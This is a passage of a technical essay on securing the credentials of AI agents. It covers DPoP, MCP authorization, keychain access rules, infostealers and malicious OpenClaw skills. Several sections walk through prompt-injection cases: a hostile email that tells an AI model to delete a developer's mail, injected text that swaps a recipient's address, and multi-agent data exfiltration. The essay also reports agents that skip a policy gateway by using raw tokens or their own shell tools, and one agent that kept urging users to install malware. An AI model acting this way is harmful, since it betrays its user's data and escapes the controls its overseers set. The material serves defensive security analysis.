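Even with these limits, a hardware key makes a theft easier to end. A thief who copies bearer tokens during a few seconds of access to the laptop at noon can have access to the mailbox for months. If the tokens are bound to a hardware key and the server requires nonces, the thief can use them only while malware is running on the laptop, so removing the malware at 3:00 cuts off the stolen tokens. The developer should still revoke the grant, because malware inside the client might have obtained new tokens bound to the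 attacker's own key.

### Mutual TLS and device-bound browser sessions

Mutual TLS (RFC 8705) binds an access token to the client's certificate. In an ordinary encrypted connection, only the server presents a certificate, but with mutual TLS the client also presents one and proves that it has the matching private key. The authorization server binds the token to a hash of the client's certificate, and the API accepts the token only over a connection that uses that certificate.

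With mutual TLS, the client doesn't need to sign a proof for each request, and TLS protects the whole message. Fett and colleagues say that TLS-based methods protect strongly against tampering and replay, but that client certificates are awkward for users in browsers. Client certificates also cause trouble when a company proxy or load balancer decrypts the traffic, because the client's TLS connection then ends before it reaches the API. Mutual TLS therefore suits connections between a company's own servers better than a command-line agent on a laptop. DPoP works on individual requests and needs no client certificate.

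Neither method protects the session cookie that a browser receives after sign-in. Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) is designed to protect it, and The Hacker News reports that Google has added DBSC to Chrome. When a user signs in to a website that supports DBSC, Chrome creates a key pair, ideally in the security chip, and gives the website the public key. The website issues a short-lived cookie, which Chrome renews by signing a challenge from the website with the private key. A copied cookie works only until it expires, like an access token when DPoP covers only the refresh token.

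*DBSC/DPOP as Complementary Technologies to FIDO Authentication* (Weeden and Ho, 2025) presents DBSC and DPoP as additions to FIDO, the family of standards behind passkeys. A passkey protects the sign-in, but a thief who copies the resulting cookie or token doesn't have to sign in. DBSC could help an agent that works in a browser, if the website supports it, but it doesn't protect the tokens that a command-line agent stores.

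### What the July 2026 revision of MCP requires

The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 includes several of these measures. But its authorization rules apply only to servers that clients reach over HTTP, so they don't cover a local server that gets a Gmail token from its environment.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires both clients and servers to store tokens securely. The rule covers servers because they may cache or log the tokens they receive. It doesn't specify a storage mechanism such as the keychain.

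Model Context Protocol also forbids token passthrough, in which an MCP server accepts a token that the authorization server did not issue for it and forwards that token to another API. If a mail server forwarded the client's token to Gmail, the token on the user's laptop would have to work at Gmail directly. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that clients could bypass the server's rate limits and monitoring, that it would be harder to tell from logs who sent a request, and that someone with a stolen token could use the server as a proxy to extract data. The mail server must instead use a separate token from Google.

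A server that connects many clients to another company's API can also give an attacker a token without theft. Such a server often uses one client ID for all of them. Once a user has approved that ID, the other company may skip its consent screen next time, even if an attacker's client started the request. The server must therefore show its own consent screen for each new client before sending the user to the other company.

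The rules on refresh tokens are divided by role:

- Authorization servers must rotate the refresh tokens of public clients, which are programs that can't keep a secret of their own, such as most desktop tools. They should also issue short-lived access tokens.
- Clients must keep refresh tokens confidential and must not assume they will receive one. They may request one by adding a scope called `offline_access`, if the authorization server lists it.
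- MCP servers should not ask for `offline_access`, because a server needs only a valid access token and has no use for the client's refresh token.

Dawson (2026) proposed the guidance on `offline_access` in *OIDC-Flavored Refresh Token Guidance*. Some authorization servers issue refresh tokens only to clients that request this scope, and major clients, including Cursor, Claude and VS Code, weren't requesting it. Arcade.dev describes the result as a connection that works in a demonstration and fails the next morning.

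Dawson also argues against issuing refresh tokens to clients that can't store them securely. But the authorization server must rely on the client's own description, so he suggests further checks, such as a list of approved domains. If the guidance works, more laptops will probably hold refresh tokens, which makes storage and rotation more important.

A token can also gain permissions during a long task. When a request needs a scope that the token lacks, the client should ask for the new scope together with all those it requested before, so that it keeps the access it already had. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes this as support for long-running agents. A token stolen late in the task may therefore give a thief more access than one stolen early.

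The Model Context Protocol (MCP) no longer has sessions of its own, so a server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping cart, gives the client an identifier, which the model passes back when it calls a tool. MCP forbids servers from treating this identifier as proof of who is calling. A server that did so would in effect be putting a bearer token in the model's context.

The revision does not make access tokens sender-constrained. Model Context Protocol requires clients to send them as bearer tokens, and its list of supporting standards does not include DPoP.

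### Who supports sender-constrained tokens

MCP's maintainers plan to change this. In their August 2026 roadmap announcement, they made finishing the DPoP specification and getting people to adopt it part of a priority area. By 16 November, the specification was still unfinished and the working group responsible for it was still forming, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). The next protocol release is due on 30 March 2027, postponed from December 2026. The maintainers describe the roadmap as current thinking, not a commitment.

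Developers can already add DPoP to MCP software themselves. Frontegg, an identity company, publishes a replacement for the standard MCP client's connection code that generates DPoP proofs. The replacement is useful only with a server that checks them.

The most important change for the developer's mailbox came in October 2026, when Google added support for DPoP. A client that opts in generates a key pair and attaches a proof when it exchanges the authorization code for a refresh token (Google, *DPoP Adoption Guide*). Owen (2026) notes in *What Google's DPoP support means for your OAuth app* that Google binds only the refresh token. After the noon theft, the thief could therefore still read her Gmail until the access token expired at 12:40, but couldn't get a new one. The benefit may be greatest for a company that stores refresh tokens for many users, such as a vault operator, as long as an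 attacker who copies the tokens can't also copy the key.

According to WorkOS, the social network Bluesky requires DPoP on every authorized request, and FAPI 2.0, a security profile used in open banking, accepts DPoP as one of two ways to bind tokens.

Software that supports DPoP may still fail to enforce it. Spring Security, a widely used Java framework, includes DPoP in version 7, but applications on version 7.1 can silently stop enforcing it until their developers turn it on explicitly, according to InfoQ's *Server-Side DPoP and Token Exchange in Spring Security 7*. A team can check by sending its API a DPoP-bound token without a proof, which the API should reject. Authorization servers can announce to clients that they support DPoP, but they have no standard way to announce that they require it. In *Cal for adoption*, Shekh-Yusef (2026) asked the working group that maintains OAuth on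 3 December 2026 whether to take up a proposal for one.

The sign-in tokens of AI coding agents appear to have weaker protection against use after theft. OpenAI explains how to copy Codex's login file from one trusted machine to another, so the login evidently isn't tied to a hardware key, and a thief's copy should work too. One exception is a session token tested by Pluto Security, which is bound to its container but works only with Anthropic's sandbox proxy.

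If a service doesn't support DPoP, a company may be able to limit access to approved network addresses. The Hacker News notes that this can stop a thief from using a stolen session elsewhere. The limit is harder to arrange for people who work from changing locations, and it doesn't stop malware on a laptop that is already on an approved network.

### What rotation and DPoP cost in practice

Rotation depends on only one client using each refresh token, but developers often want to run an agent on several machines at once. OpenAI therefore allows only one machine, or one series of jobs that run one after another, to use a given copy of Codex's login file.

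Suppose two build jobs start at the same time with the same copy of a login that is nine days old. The first job renews the login and receives a new refresh token. The second job still has the old token, so its renewal can fail. If it does, someone has to sign in again on a trusted machine and replace the file. The authorization server cannot distinguish this reuse of the old token from theft. A company whose own jobs often cause such failures may come to ignore the ones a thief causes.

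On build machines that are erased after each job, the job has to fetch the login file from secure storage, run Codex, and then save the file back, because Codex may have renewed the login. If it has, a later job that starts from the original file will present a cancelled token. A user who keeps the login in the keychain has to switch to a plaintext file before setting this up.

OpenAI prefers API keys for automation. An API key doesn't change with use, so many jobs can share one. This also means that a thief can use a copied key without causing a conflict that would reveal the theft.

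DPoP avoids these problems but has others. The client must create a new proof for every request, including retries. If a server requires a nonce, the client must be able to retry with a new one when the server sends it. A wrong clock on the client or server can make valid proofs fail. A key in a security chip can't move to another machine, so each machine needs its own sign-in.

DPoP also breaks brokers that give the agent's tools a placeholder token. A tool that supports DPoP would calculate the `ath` hash from the placeholder and include it in the signed proof. When the broker replaced the placeholder with the real token, the hash would no longer match, and the API would reject the request. To avoid this, the broker has to keep the private key as well as the token, and create each proof itself.

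## The case for limiting what the agent may do

A broker adds the Gmail token to any request the agent is allowed to make. If instructions in a hostile email cause the agent to delete the developer's mail, the broker still adds the token and the deletion succeeds. On this view, limiting what the agent can do with its access matters more than keeping the token secret. Kenney and colleagues scored their own vault as barely reducing the risk from a connector with too many permissions, which supports this argument.

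### The confused deputy

This weakness is older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A compiler there could write debugging output to any file the user named. It also kept usage statistics in a system folder, so the operators had given it permission to write in that folder, which also held the billing records. A user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records, using a permission the user did not have.

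Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file.

A mailbox agent can fail the same way. Suppose the developer's agent works through a broker, and she has approved full access to her mail because she also wants the agent to delete old automated alerts.

1. She asks the agent to find customer emails about a crash.
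2. The broker adds her token to the search, and Gmail returns the matching messages.
3. One of them, from a stranger, mentions the crash and then tells any AI assistant reading it to delete all mail from the company's security team.
4. The model follows the instruction and outputs a request to delete those messages.
5. The broker confirms that the request belongs to her session and is going to Gmail, and adds the token.
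6. Gmail confirms that the token's scope covers deletion, and deletes the messages.

No token leaked. The stranger chose what to delete, and the permission to delete it came from the developer's grant. The Tymshare case worked the same way, since the user chose the file and the permission came from the compiler.

Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to select one of its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the user had none for the billing records. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents too. In the mailbox example, the agent could receive a capability that covers only the old alerts, and the stranger's email would then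 not affect other mail.

Agents are harder to fix than the compiler in one respect, because a model receives the developer's request and the stranger's email in the same context and may mistake one for the other. The compiler had separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so a programmer could give each its own authority.

### OpenClaw and the malicious skills

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. It gains abilities from add-ons called skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish skills on its marketplace, ClawHub.

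Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* (2026) argues that OpenClaw had no system of delegation. The agent kept its keys for every service in one plaintext file that every skill could read. Encrypting the file or changing the keys would not help, because a calendar skill would still have the same access as a mail skill. Auth0 compares this to the web before OAuth, when people gave applications their passwords. It proposes giving each skill a short-lived token limited to that skill's declared purpose. Auth0 acknowledges in the article that it sells a product that issues such tokens.

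The article's main evidence is ClawHavoc, a campaign that put many malicious skills on ClawHub. The security company Koi named the campaign and described how it worked in *ClawHavoc* (2026). A typical skill looked useful, but its documentation listed a helper program that the user had to install first, and that program was malware. On Macs, the malware was Atomic Stealer, an infostealer that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month.

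Other researchers confirm that the campaign was real and large. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reports hundreds of malicious skills. The Chinese security company Antiy, in a report also called *ClawHavoc*, counted 1,184 from 12 accounts over ClawHub's history. Trend Micro analysed two samples of the Mac malware. Some of Auth0's details don't match these findings.

| Auth0's account | Researchers' findings |
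|---|---|
| 341 malicious skills at first | Correct: Koi found 341 among 2,857 skills, 335 of them from one campaign |
| Later over 800, about 20% of the marketplace | Koi counted 824 among more than 10,700, which is about 8% |
| One attacker uploaded 354 | Correct: Antiy attributes 354 uploads on 31 January to one account |
| Nearly all targeted OpenClaw's plaintext key file | Koi shows one skill reading that file directly; Trend Micro's samples took keychain items and did not take files of that type |
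| Undetected for weeks | Antiy dates the first malicious skill to 27 January, and Koi disclosed the campaign on 1 February |

The claim about the plaintext key file matters most for Auth0's argument. Most of these skills got users to run ordinary malware, and boundaries between skills don't restrict malware running under the user's account. Short-lived tokens would still have left the malware less to steal. But Auth0's own command-line tool keeps its credentials in the operating system's keyring, and the Mac malware collected keychain items.

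Auth0's tool may not separate skills from one another either. A skill searches Gmail by running the tool's mail command, and Auth0's example commands don't identify which skill is running them. A malicious skill with shell access could presumably run the same command.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later provided better evidence for Auth0's diagnosis. Between February and May 2026, it found five malicious skills that ClawHub's scanners had not blocked. Three delivered infostealers, but the other two stole no credentials and made money through the agent's own authority. One presented itself as a financial adviser and routed every recommendation through the publisher's affiliate links, which the publisher could change at any time after installation. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet to launch a token that the operator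 had arranged to buy first, at the lowest price. Keeping the agent's keys secret would not have stopped either scheme.

### How coarse the permissions are

Google advises developers to request the narrowest scope they can. The table shows the narrowest scope for some simple jobs, based on Google's *GmailScopes* and GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*.

| Job | Scope | What the scope also allows |
|---|---|---|
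| Count messages from each sender | Gmail metadata | Viewing the headers and labels of all mail |
| Find crash reports | Gmail read-only | Reading all mail and the account's settings |
| Send one reply | Gmail send | Sending any message to anyone |
| Permanently delete old alerts | Full Gmail access | Reading, sending and permanently deleting any mail |
| Read the code in one private repository | GitHub `repo` | Changing code in all the user's public and private repositories |

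GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* confirms the last row: "Currently, you can't scope source code access to read-only." GitHub has finer permissions for other kinds of token, such as the one micahflee's sandboxed agent used. Its API responses also list both the scopes a token has and the scopes the action accepts, which helps developers find excess permissions.

A scope names a kind of action, but the developer usually wants to allow that action only on particular messages or files. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, RFC 9396) defines a parameter, `authorization_details`, in which the client gives one or more structured descriptions of the access it wants. Each description has a type that determines its other fields, such as the actions, locations and kinds of data. A mail service could define a type for reading messages under one label. The developer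 would then see that limit when she gave consent, and the service would enforce it on every request.

This works only if the service has defined suitable types and the client knows how to fill them in. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, notes that the standard gives clients no way to look this up, so the two sides must agree on it separately. A bank can make such agreements with a few payment companies, but a general-purpose agent may connect to dozens of services that its developer has never dealt with. Zehavi proposes a way for clients to discover the types automatically, and error messages that show what was missing from a request.

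### Fixed rules on each request

A company doesn't have to wait for Google or GitHub to offer finer permissions. A proxy that already adds the token can check each request against its own rules first. For the mailbox agent, the rules might cover:

- **Method and path.** The agent may search and read messages, and the proxy refuses every other kind of request. A list of allowed requests is safer than a list of forbidden ones. Gmail's bulk deletion uses the POST method, for example, so a rule that blocked only DELETE requests would miss it.
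- **Recipient.** The agent may send mail only within the company. The proxy has to decode the message to check this, because Gmail receives the recipients inside the encoded text.
- **Volume.** The agent may read 200 messages an hour, which is enough for crash reports but makes copying the whole mailbox slow.
- **Content.** The proxy returns only messages sent to the support address, a limit that no Gmail scope provides.

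A rule that restricts only network addresses is much weaker. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send mail at all, injected text can make it send confidential data in a plausible email. Auth0's tool has this gap when a skill uses the tool's general request command. That command limits each token to the right service's addresses but lets the agent compose the request. Auth0 offers control over individual files and folders as a separate product.

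Rules like these don't depend on how well the model resists manipulation. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) gave 15 models eight attack scenarios based on real incidents. The models that completed the test refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused only half. Kodathala then put a gateway on a separate machine, where the agent could not read or change the rules. The gateway checked who had sent the latest message, which tools that person could use, and the paths, addresses and recipients in each tool call. With the gateway in place, no attack succeeded with any model.

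In a separate test on simulated banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven tool calls that the attacker wanted, but also one legitimate payment to a new recipient. Rules that restrict payments to a fixed list of recipients typically have this drawback, because they block new suppliers as well as thieves. Seven calls are too few to establish how often the gateway would fail, and Kodathala designed both the gateway and the test.

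Kodathala states that checking the sender's identity works against an attacker who pretends to be somebody else, such as the agent's owner, but not against a hostile email that the agent reads while working for the developer. The resulting request carries the developer's authority, so only the rules on recipients, paths and volume can stop it. Even with those rules, a series of permitted calls may add up to something she didn't want.

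### CaMeL and the separation of instructions from data

Fixed rules apply to a request after the model has composed it. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, limits how far untrusted text can influence the request in the first place. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's idea of using two models, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains. One model plans the work and never reads untrusted text. A second model, which can't use tools, reads that text instead.

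Suppose the developer asks for a summary of the crash reports to go to her colleague Sam:

1. The planning model sees only her request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that searches the mail, summarises the results, finds Sam's address in her contacts and sends him the summary.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the messages in a variable that the planning model never reads.
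3. The reading model summarises the messages.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from. Before it sends anything, it checks the values against a policy, such as a rule that the recipient's address must not come from an email.

An instruction to delete mail in one of the messages has no effect, because the program has no deletion step. If injected text replaces Sam's address with the attacker's, the policy blocks the message, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains. But the attacker can still affect the summary. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that separating the models prevents unplanned actions but doesn't necessarily prevent data manipulation. For example, a false crash report could send Sam looking for a bug in the wrong place.

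Strict policies reduce the number of tasks an agent can complete. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on 16 simulated banking tasks, three times with each of two models. With policies off, it completed 32 of 48 runs with one model and 34 with the other, and about 1% or fewer of the attacks succeeded. With policies on, no attack succeeded, but it completed only 18 of 48 runs with either model. Many ordinary tasks require the agent to act on something it has read, such as an account number on a bill, and the policies forbid this.

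Later designs recovered much of that loss. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose planning model can approve particular uses of untrusted data in advance, before that data could have influenced it. This agent completed between 31 and 36 of the 48 runs, depending on the model, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked it to read a file and make the payment described there, and the attacker had changed the file. Tracking where data came from cannot resolve such a case, because the user did ask the agent to follow the file. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also compared two policies on a wider set of tasks. The agent completed 62.5% of them under a policy based on the origin of data, and 33.2% under a stricter policy on information flow.

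CaMeL can also fail when agents delegate to one another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The first agent read a database that contained a hidden instruction and correctly treated the contents as untrusted. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its written request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

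The solution was to send instructions and data separately, so that the receiving agent's planning model sees only the instructions. On a larger set of tasks with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the new method. Almost all the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without protection, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks adapted to the model might still succeed. On a separate test of ordinary work, CaMeL lowered the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, so the loss may keep shrinking as models improve.

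### Approvals that show the action

Some actions are too risky to allow automatically but too useful to forbid, so the agent has to ask for approval. Kovyrin found that a fingerprint prompt is weak for this purpose if it doesn't show which command will use the secret. In *Making 1Password accessible to coding agents*, he adds that his own tool's more detailed prompts also serve as status reports. Sometimes a prompt is the first sign that an agent is about to do something he didn't intend, and he can refuse and redirect it before it receives a secret.

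The prompt also shows the agent's reason for the request, but a model following injected instructions can write a convincing one. The command and the list of secrets are more reliable because the tool carries out exactly what it displays, although a command that runs a script shows little about what the script does.

A good approval prompt for the mailbox would show the effect of the request. "Permanently delete 4,000 messages from 212 senders?" would alert the developer to the hostile email, but "Allow the mail tool?" would not.

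The objection is that people stop reading prompts they see all day. Kovyrin doesn't report how many prompts his team refuses. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 works on defences, leaves open how willing and able users are to intervene.

Attackers already exploit the habit of approving. According to Trend Micro, the Mac malware in OpenClaw skills displayed a fake request for the user's password, then asked for permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager. OpenClaw users might already have granted that permission. When the agent ran on GPT-4o, it sometimes kept prompting the user to install the malware. Approvals therefore work best for a few irreversible actions, such as permanent deletion or sending mail outside the company, while fixed rules decide the rest.

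### Why the token still has to stay secret

Supporters of keychains and brokers have a strong reply to this approach, which is that a thief who copies the Gmail token can send requests straight to Gmail, bypassing the proxy's rules, CaMeL's interpreter and the approval prompts. Only the limits Google enforces, such as the token's scope and expiry time, still apply.

The agent can bypass the rules by using the token directly, as Polencic's agent did with his Google tokens when his tool lacked a command. Rules on individual requests therefore need a broker to ensure that the proxy has the only usable copy of the token. Kodathala's gateway includes a broker for this reason.

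The agent must also have no way to perform the action except through the gateway. When Kodathala tested the gateway with two agents whose own shell, file and web tools were still enabled, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. Kodathala's remedy is to disable the overlapping tools and block the agent's other network connections.

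## Do keychain access rules stop real token theft?

Supporters and critics of the keychain disagree most about malicious code that is already running under the user's account. On Windows and GNOME, such code can usually get a token from the system's store without a prompt. The disagreement is therefore mainly about the Mac, where an access-control list can limit an item to particular programs. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the security company Silverfort argued about this in the case of Claude Code's own login.

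### The keychain item that Claude Code creates

Claude Code on a Mac saves its tokens in a single keychain item. According to Silverfort's *Skipping the lock*, the item holds the access and refresh tokens for the user's Anthropic account, plus the tokens for any connected MCP servers. Silverfort found that any program running as the user could read all of it without a password prompt or fingerprint check.

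By default, macOS trusts whichever program created a keychain item to read it later. Claude Code creates its item by running a general-purpose Apple command-line tool that comes with every Mac, so the access-control list names that tool as the only trusted reader. Any program can run the tool, so any program can get the tokens.

Claude Desktop instead uses Electron's safeStorage, so its keychain item holds an encryption key rather than the tokens. Only the signed Claude application is on the key's access list, and when Silverfort tried to read the key with Apple's tool, macOS asked for the login password. Claude Code also has a valid developer signature, so it could use Apple's programming interface to create a keychain item bound to itself. Silverfort confirmed the weakness in Claude Code 2.1.185 and thinks it very likely affects other versions.

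Silverfort also argues that credential theft is easier to detect on Windows and Linux, where Claude Code uses a plaintext file, than on a Mac, where it uses the keychain. Security software has long watched for programs that open credential files, but a silent keychain read produces no file event. The argument is fair, though the keychain item is still better protected against accidental exposure.

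### What the two companies argued

Silverfort reported the weakness on 25 June 2026, and Anthropic closed the report 19 minutes later as out of scope. Anthropic fully trusts processes running as the same user, so in its view a rule about individual programs adds no meaningful boundary. Expert Insights' *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS* (2026) explains the reasoning. Malicious code in the account could wait for Claude Code to use the token, or capture the password when the user types it into a prompt. On this view, protecting the token depends on keeping malicious code out of the account.

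The best argument for Silverfort's side is that a lot of malware runs only briefly. A malicious package's install script may run for a few seconds, copy what it can find and exit. If macOS shows a prompt, the script gets nothing unless the user approves, and the user learns that something is wrong. Attacks of this kind are common. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* describes supply-chain attacks in the first half of 2026 in which compromised packages collected developers' credentials, which attackers then used to compromise the next target.

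Silverfort asked for a second review on 2 July and later sent Anthropic a draft of its article. On 24 July, Anthropic reported no factual concerns and kept its classification, but said it was now tracking a tighter access rule as extra hardening. Expert Insights sees a tension between these positions, since Anthropic would have no reason to change the rule if it added no protection. The tension is fairly mild, because Anthropic can want a prompt as extra hardening without calling the open keychain item a vulnerability. Calling it one would commit Anthropic to keeping other programs in the account away from the token, which a prompt can't guarantee.

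The companies agree that the change is worth making but disagree about how much it matters. Anthropic had apparently not announced the change by early December 2026. Users can check their installation in Apple's Keychain Access application, which shows the programs trusted to access each item.

If the agent runs without a sandbox, a command the model writes could also read the login from the keychain without triggering a prompt. A prompt would at least give the developer a chance to notice.

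### Mac malware that gets the password first

Infostealers take keychain contents from Macs. In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) described an infection in which the infostealer MacSync collected keychain material, browser data, and cloud and SSH credentials. Microsoft confirmed that the malware had sent data out. In a related campaign, Microsoft found criminals posting fake troubleshooting advice on blogs. Mac users who followed it installed MacSync, Shub Stealer or Atomic Stealer, which took keychain entries and other files.

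Mac infostealers often get the user's password, which is simpler than bypassing an access-control list, so these reports don't show malware bypassing one. The malware in *Breakdown of an Ongoing macOS Infostealer Campaign* copies the keychain files and, if it needs to unlock the keychain, displays a fake "Required Application Helper" dialog to get the password. *Modular macOS Stealer Uses Kill Loops to Force Password Entry* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that ClickLock locked victims out of their Macs until they gave up a password.

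This counts against Silverfort's proposed fix, though not decisively. The prompt that protects Claude Desktop's key asks for the login password. Silverfort's test showed that an attacker who can't answer the prompt gets nothing, but malware that has already tricked the user into revealing the password may be able to answer it. The fix would therefore help most against install scripts and other code designed to go unnoticed, and least against the Mac infostealers that routinely ask for a password.

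An access-control list gives even less protection to a stolen keychain file. macOS enforces the list when a program requests an item. A thief who has the file and its password can try to decrypt it with other software on another computer, where nothing enforces the list.

Apple has recently made that much harder. *Locked Down Passkey and Keychain Backups* (Tsai, 2026) dates the change to macOS 26.4 and collects several people's tests. Rich Trouton, who writes about managing Macs, found that a login keychain copied to another Mac no longer opens, even with the correct password, apparently because decryption also needs keys held in the original Mac's Secure Enclave. Howard Oakley, another Mac specialist, got the same result when he copied a keychain from his Mac mini to a virtual machine.

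Many Mac users dislike the change. The developer Jeff Johnson complained that anyone whose Mac breaks or disappears now loses the login keychain too, even with a copy of the file, and that Apple had not publicised this. Losing the only copy of a password could be serious, but losing an OAuth token hardly matters because the user can sign in again and get a new one. A thief now has to extract the tokens while the malware is still running on the victim's Mac. The change probably protects tokens in stolen keychain files better than any access-control list could.

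All of these protections depend on macOS enforcing them properly, and in 2026 it twice failed to. Wiz's *CVE-2026-28864* describes a flaw that let a local attacker reach a user's keychain items without authorization. The flaw has a severity score of only 3.3 out of 10, and Apple fixed it in March, in macOS 26.4 and in updates to older versions. But macOS 26.4 also introduced a new problem. Tsai (2026), in *Accessing the Keychain Without the Password*, quotes the researcher Bob Gendler's finding that the keychain would accept any password, and that a person could reset its password without knowing the old one. MITRE's *CVE-2026-43728* (2026) records a fix in macOS 26.6 in July, and Gendler considers the problem mostly fixed.

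### Microsoft's tokens on the Mac

Like Claude Code, Microsoft's sign-in library caches tokens in the macOS Keychain. It uses access groups so a user who signs in to one application doesn't have to sign in again to another from the same developer. Dirk-Jan of Outsider Security cites earlier work by Thomas Naunheim on how an attacker could abuse and replay a refresh token that Microsoft's Edge browser kept in the Keychain.

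A shared login creates another problem, because some program has to decide which other programs may use it. The DEF CON talk *Original Sin of SSO* (2025) described weaknesses in Microsoft's Company Portal, which companies use to manage employees' Macs. Under certain conditions, attackers could bypass its check on the requesting process and obtain tokens. A strict keychain rule doesn't help much if a program allowed to read the item then gives tokens to the wrong caller.

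### What thieves' collections contain

Data from real thefts should show whether keychain rules matter in practice, but most published figures are about browser cookies and files.

The most detailed figures come from Okta, which analysed a batch of infostealer data that criminals released free on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The batch came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and contained 44,791 different JSON web tokens, which are signed strings that some services use to record who a user is and what they may do. Okta judged that 555 of these were probably for signing in to AI services. It also found 2,937 encrypted tokens of a related kind, most of them set by OpenAI. Across the two kinds, 1,843 had not expired on the day of the release.

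Okta doesn't make clear whether the 1,843 unexpired tokens were all for AI services. Users or services may also have revoked some of them, which would make those tokens useless.

Okta's count by provider covers browser cookies. It found 561 Anthropic cookies on 404 machines, about 7% of those infected, and 164 of the cookies had not expired. Okta concludes that a majority of the infected machines had AI-related session tokens, but that majority depends on including Google's general sign-in cookies, which were on 4,144 machines and cover all of Google's services.

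Newer malware also targets AI tools' files. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reports the security company Symantec's findings on Aoki, an infostealer first seen in 2026. Early versions took browser, password-manager and cryptocurrency data. The newest version also takes Claude Code's settings file, two Codex configuration files, cookies from the Claude and ChatGPT desktop applications, and tokens for several other coding assistants. The targets Coker names do not include the separate file where Claude Code keeps its login on Windows and Linux.

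IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026) summarises Wiz's findings from a larger collection. Amazon cloud credentials made up 46% of the stolen secrets and AI platforms about 5%, mostly OpenAI API keys. The infostealers Lumma, RedLine and Vidar accounted for 85.7% of the incidents. All three are Windows malware, so these figures provide very little evidence about access rules on a Mac.

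The table separates what each source reports by where the thieves found it.

| Source | Browser or application cookies | Files | Keychain items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta, August 2026 data | Sign-in cookies for Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and others | 24 working API keys | None reported |
| Coker, on Aoki | Claude and ChatGPT desktop applications | Claude Code and Codex settings | None reported |
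| IntelFusions, on Wiz's data | Sessions for Amazon's console, GitHub, GitLab and ChatGPT | Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud credentials | None reported |
| Microsoft, on MacSync | Browser data | Cloud and SSH credentials | Yes, contents not itemised |

Only the last row is directly relevant to the dispute, and it doesn't show which items the thieves could read or whether any belonged to an AI agent. None of these sources reports an infostealer reading Claude Code's keychain item. That isn't strong evidence that such theft doesn't happen, because Okta and Wiz don't give separate figures for Macs.

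The categories also overlap on a Mac. Chrome on a Mac encrypts its cookies with a key kept in the keychain, so a thief with usable Chrome cookies may have got past a keychain rule to read them. *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* (Arntz, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in late August 2026 that infostealers were stealing Claude session cookies and using people's accounts. *Un stealer Mac s'attaque à tes sessions Claude* (MacSouverain, 2026), from a small French site, says that a few of these cases involved Atomic Stealer on Macs. If any of those victims used Chrome, their cases could show how well a keychain prompt works, but nobody has published the details.

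Chrome's experience on Windows favours Anthropic's argument. In 2024, Google introduced App-Bound Encryption to stop other programs running as the user from decrypting the browser's data, much as an access-control list is supposed to do on a Mac. Okta notes that infostealer developers quickly found workarounds. Chrome has enough users to make that effort worthwhile, but thieves may not bother with a command-line tool that has far fewer, at least until its tokens become valuable enough.

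The same data supports moving tokens out of plaintext files. IntelFusions reports that GitHub's command-line tool writes a plaintext token only if the machine has no system keyring, while GitLab's writes one unless the user chooses the keyring. Malware that only collects files from known locations would miss a token in the keyring, at least until its developers add code to request it.

### Theft that never reads the keychain

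Even a perfect access rule has to let the genuine client read its own token, so it can't stop that client from sending the token to an attacker. Two teams found ways to make Claude Code leak its credential like this.

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes a flaw that researchers at the security company Check Point found in Claude Code. A settings file in a code repository could change the address to which Claude Code sent its requests to the model. When a developer opened such a repository, Claude Code asked whether to trust it, but started sending requests before the developer answered. Each request included the developer's API key, so a stranger could write a repository that sent the key to their own server.

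Anthropic's API lets several keys share a workspace, and Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a stolen key gave read and write access to files other developers had uploaded there. Check Point reported the flaw in October 2025. Anthropic fixed it in December by making Claude Code ask whether the developer trusts the repository, and wait for the answer, before contacting the network. The fix still depends on the developer refusing to trust a malicious repository.

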